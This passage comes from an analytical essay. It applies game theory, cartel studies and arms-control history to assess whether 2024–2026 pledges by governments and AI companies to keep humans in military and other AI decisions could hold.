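| Maximum risk | Both always choose Safe | Both always choose Unsafe | One Unsafe choice against a rival that always chooses Safe |
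|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 |

At 60% and 90%, both companies do far better with mutual restraint than in a reckless race, but either can beat a rival that stays safe by choosing Unsafe just once. At 10%, both do slightly better by racing, so there is no dilemma.

The researchers registered two hypotheses before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about equally often at a maximum risk of 60% and of 90%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% version later. All their other findings are exploratory and need confirmation, because the researchers looked for these patterns after the main tests had failed.

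The clearest exploratory pattern was that people copied their rivals. Other things equal, the odds of choosing Unsafe were 80% to 90% higher if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. People whose first choice was Unsafe were also more likely to choose it again later.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to switch to Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant when the analysis included each player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). After a player had chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these are only associations, since each choice depends on everything both players have done before.

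Racing in the experiment resembles dropping human approval of a laboratory's research decisions to move faster. If the copying is real, a second laboratory could follow one visible breach even when it would have preferred to hold back. But a company in the experiment endangered only itself, while an oversight commitment is partly meant to prevent harm to others. Companies in the experiment also couldn't make promises, and they could punish a breach only by racing too.

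### What happens to cartels

Cartels have much more at stake than laboratory players. They are a fairly good test of agreements that courts don't enforce, since members have to detect and punish cheating themselves.

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly data from 1880 to 1886 on the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel. Changes in demand and costs alone could not explain the movements in prices. The data fitted better with a cartel that switched between cooperation and price wars, as in Green and Porter's theory of punishment under uncertain evidence.

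Later economists have studied what set off the price wars. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, compared Green and Porter's theory with Rotemberg and Saloner's account of booms and found some support for Green and Porter. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee*, traced some of the instability to unexpected booms in the New York corn market, which they also considered consistent with Green and Porter. Six years of evidence from one cartel is probably too little to settle what caused the price wars, but it shows that an agreement can break down repeatedly and recover each time.

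Patience seems to matter too. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) compares a cartel of railways, which carried heavy debts, with a cartel of express delivery companies, which were all creditors. The railway cartel often broke down, while the express cartel never did in the same period. Debt may not explain the difference, since the comparison covers only two cartels, but the contrast fits the argument that a start-up short of money is a less reliable party to an agreement than a rich company.

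Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed studies of many cartels. Cheating and poor monitoring occasionally ended a cartel, but new competitors and disputes over how to adapt the agreement when the market changed were bigger problems. Cartels whose organisation was flexible enough to renegotiate were more likely to survive. Better inspections would not remove the corresponding dangers to an oversight commitment, which are new laboratories and a growing temptation to automate as AI improves.

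The average cartel in *What Determines Cartel Success?* lasted about five years. If an oversight commitment also lasted five years on average, with a constant 20% chance of ending each year, a party that otherwise discounted the future at 5% would have a δ of about 0.76, which is above both thresholds in the running example. But durations vary widely around that average, with many cartels breaking up quickly and others lasting far longer.

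Levenstein and Suslow's later work, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, separates cartels that competition authorities ended from those that collapsed for other reasons, such as defection or quarrels. Changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long a cartel lasted, but market interest rates did not. Cartels that planned how to compensate members when demand varied were significantly less likely to break up. Those that retaliated against suspected cheating were more likely to collapse without intervention by the authorities. Retaliation may be partly a symptom, since a cartel in trouble has more cheating to punish. Even so, the results favour compensation over mutual punishment, as the calculations with unreliable alarms did.

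### The cartels nobody found

Most modern evidence about cartels comes from those that the authorities caught, which may be unusual. Suppose half of all cartels last one year and half last ten, for a true average of 5.5 years. Suppose also that investigators have a 10% chance of finding evidence for each year that a cartel operated, and find it only after the cartel has ended. They will discover 10% of the short-lived cartels and about 65% of the long-lived ones. The cartels they discover will have lasted 8.8 years on average.

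The opposite bias is also possible, because members who fall out may report one another. The files may then contain too many failed cartels and too few well-disciplined ones. Researchers cannot simply correct for this, because they do not know how many cartels remain hidden. The railway cartel is valuable partly because it operated before the Sherman Act of 1890, so historians could learn about it without a prosecutor having to uncover it.

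Even a complete list of cartels would be an imperfect guide to oversight commitments. Cartels usually have to hide, while AI companies could announce their promise, hire auditors and accept help from governments. But cartel members can often check compliance by counting sales or watching prices, and it is much harder to find out whether a person used judgment. Cartel members also earn higher profits from the start, while much of the benefit of human oversight comes from preventing a disaster. The evidence from cartels is probably most useful for understanding what ends an agreement and least useful for predicting how long one would last.

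### Arms agreements that held and failed

States matter most for military decisions, and they have limited weapons many times without a court to enforce the agreements. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) reviews cases from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. Its main lesson about monitoring is that formal inspections are neither necessary nor sufficient for an agreement to hold.

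| Agreement | How others could check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | International inspections | Largely successful, though Syria used gas |
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF, 1987) | Inspections | In force for three decades, abandoned in 2019 |
| 1899 ban on expanding bullets | No formal system | Many states still follow it |
| Ban on permanently blinding lasers | No formal system | Very successful so far |
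| Early limits on submarine warfare and bombing cities | Victims saw the breaches | Collapsed in wartime |

The limits on bombing and submarines failed even though everyone could see the violations, such as a burning city or a sunken merchant ship. The rules permitted these weapons against some targets and banned them against others, and commanders found such rules hard to follow once a war had started. By contrast, a complete ban on blinding lasers is easy to understand, and armies lose little by obeying it because they may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily.

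CNAS attributes much wartime restraint to fear of retaliation. Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas took effect, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that they would stop observing it if another country broke it, which is close to a trigger strategy. In the Second World War, Germany murdered people with gas but never used it against a power that could retaliate in kind. This pattern is what a repeated game would predict, though fear of retaliation was probably not the only reason for it, since CNAS also gives weight to states' own standards of acceptable conduct.

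Formal verification has become rarer. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) examines 128 agreements made between 1817 and 2021, using a database from Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Nearly 40% had no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, leaving the world's two largest nuclear arsenals without a formal monitoring agreement.

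These figures come from a two-day research event and describe what the treaties provided for, not how well states complied. The categories are also rough. Wan and colleagues include the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in the great age of independent inspection, but CNAS notes that each side checked those agreements by its own means, such as satellites. States can monitor a treaty well without inspectors if it covers objects as large as missile silos or battleships, but human approval of AI decisions isn't visible in that way.

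Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states negotiate limits on autonomous weapons without waiting for the major powers, as they did for cluster munitions. The resulting treaty has 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war. A similar treaty on human control might pressure outsiders, but it would have little direct effect on the states with the most advanced military AI.

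### Did monitoring make states comply?

States choose which treaties to sign, so a good record of compliance may show only that they avoided promises they did not want to keep. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument in 1996. They thought many treaties were easy to keep because they required little more than states would have done anyway, and that more demanding cooperation would need stronger enforcement. CNAS's cases partly support this view, since most successful bans cover weapons that are not especially effective.

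This does not explain every case. Gas has military value, if only because it forces enemy soldiers to fight in masks, but armies mostly gave it up. The INF Treaty required both superpowers to destroy missiles they had already deployed.

The compliance rate can also mislead as a measure of whether monitoring works. Suppose 50 possible treaties require no real sacrifice and another 50 do. Without monitoring, states sign only the 50 easy ones and keep them all. With monitoring, they also sign 30 of the demanding ones and keep 27. The number of treaties kept rises from 50 to 77, but the compliance rate falls from 100% to 96%, so someone who looked only at compliance would conclude that monitoring had done harm. Monitoring can also reduce cooperation, since Coe and Vaynman found that intrusive monitoring can prevent a deal.

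A better test would follow the same states before and after their monitoring changes. New START may eventually provide one. Its inspections stopped in 2020, during the pandemic, and never resumed, well before its limits expired. If both countries now stay near the old limits, inspections were probably not what held them there. A rapid build-up would be harder to interpret, because either the end of inspections or the end of the limits could have caused it.

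The selection problem is a reason to distrust comparisons between a human oversight agreement and popular treaties. States have readily banned weapons they hardly wanted, but many want AI that decides faster than a person can. CNAS adds that a state probably could not tell whether a rival was keeping to a limit on AI in nuclear command.

Like the failed rules on submarines and bombers, a promise to require human approval permits the technology but restricts how people use it. That comparison is most worrying for decisions in battle. CNAS finds that complicated rules have worked better in peacetime, especially between two parties. A commitment on large training runs or loan decisions would at least not depend on soldiers obeying it under attack.

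## Do the commitments made so far meet these conditions?

A self-enforcing promise to keep humans in decisions needs a clear definition of breach, a way to detect one, a punishment the other parties would carry out, a manageable number of parties, and future benefits worth protecting. By early December 2026, governments and AI companies had made several promises about controlling AI, but none met all five conditions. The closest thing to an oversight commitment between rivals was the understanding Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026.

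### The Shenzhen understanding

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding in a television interview the next day. He said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. SI, short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent also said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

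These are two different promises. A drone strike on one truck is a military decision, but probably not a major operation. The word "involved" is also vague. If a general orders an offensive and AI then picks every target, a human was involved in launching it, but no human was in the loop for the individual strikes.

China's account was more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi said the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. Human control could mean many things besides human approval of military decisions. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China worries about AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security.

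The US broadcaster VOA found that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement. Neither government has publicly explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed in China on the value of at least minimal guardrails. When asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ* reports.

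Without a definition, the parties cannot make good use of even accurate evidence. Suppose that under a clear rule, a breach has a 50% chance per round of setting off an alarm (d) and an honest party has a 5% chance (f). With the payoffs from the running example and a threat of permanent breach, the lowest δ that sustains the agreement is 0.71. Now suppose the rule is vague. A can explain away half of the breaches that B notices, so d falls to 25%, and B mistakes honest operations for breaches twice as often, so f rises to 10%. The lowest δ is then 0.95, which is too high for the patient party, whose δ is 0.86.

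Neither government has announced a punishment for a breach, though each has ways to hurt the other. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. China could resume its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since its suspension of the ban was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. But the two countries use these measures in a wider dispute over trade and technology, so the measures would deter a breach only if each state expected the other to ease them in return for compliance.

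Competition over AI makes a breach tempting, so it is hard to accept Bessent's statement that the understanding had nothing to do with that competition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries can. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its use of AI and drones.

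The fifth condition, a future worth protecting, is only partly met. The two countries will have to deal with each other for decades, but their understanding seems to depend heavily on two leaders. Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem as long as both were in charge, and Trump has about two years left in office. Suppose the understanding were certain to end when he leaves, and A expected B to comply until then unless B discovered a breach. With the running payoffs, A would gain from a breach now unless B could respond within about a year. With one year left, B would have to respond within six months. A known end would also allow cooperation to unravel from the last day backwards.

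Trump also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. Taken literally, this suggests that the winner of the AI race could stop worrying about retaliation. In the running example, a party that thinks a breach has a 50% chance of giving it a decisive advantage will breach however patient it is. But Trump was talking about the AI race in general, and may not think that removing people from military decisions would win it.

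### Why nuclear launch is an easier promise

Xi and Joe Biden made a narrower promise in November 2024. The White House said they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Each government could therefore show that the other had publicly accepted the promise, which neither can do with the military pledge from Shenzhen.

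The 2024 statement also specifies one decision, the use of nuclear weapons, but it doesn't cover anything that leads up to it. *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the Singapore research institute RSIS, distinguishes that decision from the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications. A president could make the final decision after an AI system had detected a supposed attack, estimated its size and recommended a response. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) therefore emphasises how nuclear-armed states define the process that leads to a decision on nuclear use.

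Detection is no better than in the Shenzhen understanding. As CNAS pointed out, a state probably could not tell whether its rival was limiting AI in nuclear command. The promise may hold anyway, because neither government has much reason to break it. A mistaken launch could bring nuclear retaliation on the state that launched, so that state bears much of the risk. In the running example, suppose that automating the decision created a 1-in-400 chance per year of an accident that reduced the state's payoff by 1,000. The expected loss is 2.5 a year, which lowers T from 5 to 2.5. That is less than the 3 the state gets by complying, so it would do better to keep humans in the decision even if its rival could not detect a violation.

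In 2022, the United States, Britain and France agreed to keep human control over nuclear launches without waiting for China, according to The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground on Military Use* (2024). China hesitated to join, partly because it might look as though Washington had coaxed it into accepting an American position. By September 2025, Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* described a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising a nuclear launch. These commitments are probably an example of the selection problem that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom identified, in which states readily promise what they would have done anyway. Such a promise can still be useful if it reassures a rival, but keeping it is little evidence that the same states would keep a harder one.

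Conventional fighting is a much harder case. CNAS (2021) describes a fear among both Chinese and American experts that autonomous systems could speed up combat until people can no longer control it. Chinese scholars call this a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar". An air-defence crew that waits for approval may lose the battle, so T is high and S, the payoff from complying alone, is very low.

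There are also far more decisions to approve. At a military-AI summit in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister recalled that 117 Ukrainian drones took off one day in June 2025 from the roofs of small wooden houses inside Russia (Brekelmans, 2026, *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM*). A rule that a person must approve each drone's target would have required up to 117 decisions that day. Under Bessent's second formulation, one approval of the whole operation might be enough.

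The difference between nuclear and conventional decisions could shrink. In 2023, the Pentagon expected China to keep much of its growing nuclear arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, according to Asia Financial. If a leader has only minutes to respond to a warning, an automatic response becomes more tempting. But China is also putting nuclear missiles on new submarines, which are harder to destroy in a surprise attack and so give its leaders more time to decide.

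### Declarations by larger groups

The summit in Spain was the third on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, a series that the Netherlands started in 2023. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, another Reuters report, 35 of the 85 countries that attended signed the declaration. The United States and China both declined.

In the same report, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma", because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves relative to their adversaries. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, 李, who directs a technology institute at a Chinese state think tank, uses the same term and argues that neither side will pause alone, for fear of losing ground in areas such as military AI. However, this fear, like the US officials' remarks about autonomous weapons, fits an assurance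 game as well as a prisoner's dilemma.

A few more countries signed later, but the total is still lower than at either of the first two summits:

| Summit | Countries that endorsed its document |
|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 40 by late February |

These figures come from RSIS (2026), which adds that it is unclear whether there will be another summit. The Free Press Journal's *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens* reports that the United States had supported a more modest text at earlier summits. Several delegates said poor relations between Washington and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign. The low number is therefore partly a result of diplomatic tensions, and not only of how much countries value human control.

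The declaration contains 20 principles, some of which concern risk assessment, robust testing and personnel training. A state could follow these and still let a well-tested weapon choose its own targets. The declaration is not binding, and without the two leading AI powers it does little to reassure the states most worried about those powers.

The UN has discussed autonomous weapons for years, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, but its resolutions do not bind states. In late 2025, its disarmament committee voted overwhelmingly for two resolutions calling for more scrutiny of military AI, with the United States and Russia opposed, according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*.

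After the Shenzhen meeting, Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟* reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross was still calling for binding rules. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict or whose effects nobody can control, and to restrict the others. Breach of such a ban would be easier to define than breach of a commitment to "responsible" use, although states would still have to agree on how predictable a weapon must be. SIPRI notes that the weapons talks emphasise accountability, judgement and the ability to intervene, but that states interpret these ideas very differently.

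### What AI companies have promised

Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

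These commitments are clearer than most government promises, because it is easy to tell whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. But they do not reserve any decision for a person. A company could let AI agents choose its experiments, approve one another's code and start its training runs, and still keep these commitments as long as it had a safety team and an auditor and met the standards. The auditor might object that this was dangerous, but the company would not have broken any commitment to human oversight.

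The accord could still help support human oversight. Its control standards could include a short list of decisions that need human approval, and an auditor with access to logs and staff could check whether people had made them. These audits might complement the work of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI already admit. But rivals would need to see the auditors' conclusions, and a company that lost an auditor's approval would need to face a penalty, perhaps the loss of government contracts. Chinese laboratories are also outside the accord, so the six companies might see human approval as a competitive disadvantage.

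Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that they promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

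Testing can show that a model is reliable, but that is as much a reason to let it decide alone as to keep checking it. Incident alerts are more useful to rivals, but only when a breach causes an incident. If removing people had a 5% chance per year of causing a serious incident, and companies reported half of these incidents, the detection probability would be 2.5% a year. Even with no false alarms, the lowest δ that could sustain the agreement in the running example would be about 0.98.

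| Commitment | Definition of breach | Detection | Punishment | Parties | Future worth protecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi nuclear statement | Fairly clear, for the final decision only | None agreed | None agreed | 2 | Strong |
| Shenzhen understanding | "Major" and "involved" undefined | None agreed | None agreed | 2 | Strong for the countries, less so for their leaders |
| Spanish summit declaration | Broad principles | No inspections | None, non-binding | 40, without the US or China | Weak while the main rivals stay out |
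| White House Accord | Clear on auditors, but reserves no decisions for people | Outside auditors | None announced | 6 firms | Government goodwill |
| Paris Call | Testing "where appropriate" | Incident alerts | None announced | 6 countries and 10 firms | Mainly reputation |

The last column is a rough judgement. The US–China promises in the table are about keeping decisions with humans but include no monitoring, while companies have promised some monitoring without reserving decisions for humans.

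### Can a vague promise help?

Governments often start with vague promises because they cannot yet agree on precise ones. At their September summit in Washington, the US and China agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Lonergan argues that the US–China talks on AI are best judged as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and improve communication. Lonergan also notes that the talks and the channel have no verification or enforcement.

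A channel could still reduce false alarms. Suppose jamming cuts an army's drones off from their operators, and its rival suspects that the drones are choosing their own targets. The army could use the channel to explain what happened. Such explanations might cut the false-alarm rate f from 20% to 5%, though guilty parties could also use them to excuse some breaches, lowering d from 50% to 40%. The lowest δ would then still drop from 0.91 to 0.77, low enough for the patient party.

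Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that a hotline's usefulness would depend on its staff and on how much priority each government gave it (*Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI*, 2026). In ThePrint, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America describes a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents as an important starting point.

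Vague talks can also lead to better terms. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each team compiled its own definitions so that the other would know exactly what it meant. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits five years of these talks with laying the groundwork for the 2024 nuclear statement. Brookings co-hosted the talks, so it has some interest in crediting them, but the timing is consistent with its account.

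The process is slow, however. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the two sides had still not agreed on a shared glossary by October 2025, and that the American terms did not include "meaningful human control", which Chinese experts had begun to define. Official positions can change quickly, though. On the day of the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times. Bessent announced the military understanding eight weeks later.

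A public promise might also persuade a nervous party to try cooperation. Suppose complying alone is worth −5 to A, as it might be to an army in battle, and A has a δ of 0.86. If every breach is visible, A should start by complying only if it thinks there is at least a 37% chance that B will too. A declaration that raised A's estimate of that chance from 30% to 40% would change A's choice. Declarations work best in an assurance game, and they don't make an invisible breach less profitable.

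The opposite danger is that a vague promise makes a breach easier to hide. In the running example, suppose A promises to keep its people but secretly removes them, while B, which would otherwise have removed its own, keeps them because it believes A. B then gets 0 instead of 1, and A gets 5 instead of 1. The promise therefore benefits a party that plans to cheat, at its honest rival's expense.

An army could do this without technically breaking its word. Sky News Arabia describes an AI system that gathers the information, nominates a target and picks the time of attack before asking an officer to approve. If the officer lacks time or independent information, the approval is a formality, even though a human was "involved". This could happen without either army planning a breach. Liao told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could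 come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

The wording of domestic US policy can also leave room to remove human approval. In June 2026, Trump directed US security agencies to adopt AI faster while keeping systems controllable and preserving accountability, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). But a commander could be accountable for an autonomous weapon without approving any of its attacks. That month, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability, judgement and skills as the US military adopts AI, Frudd reports. Congress has not passed them. A law with a specific approval rule would give China firmer evidence than a minister's interview, because the government would have to change or break the law to abandon the rule. However, China still could not see whether a classified programme complied.

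The harm from vague wording depends on the decision. For nuclear launch, it may matter little, since both governments have their own reasons to keep people in charge and mainly learn from the statement what the other already intends. For fast conventional attacks, both armies want the speed they would lose by keeping the promise, and each can decide what counts as "major". Negotiators can build on the Shenzhen understanding, but until they define its terms, it gives neither army much reason to give up that speed.
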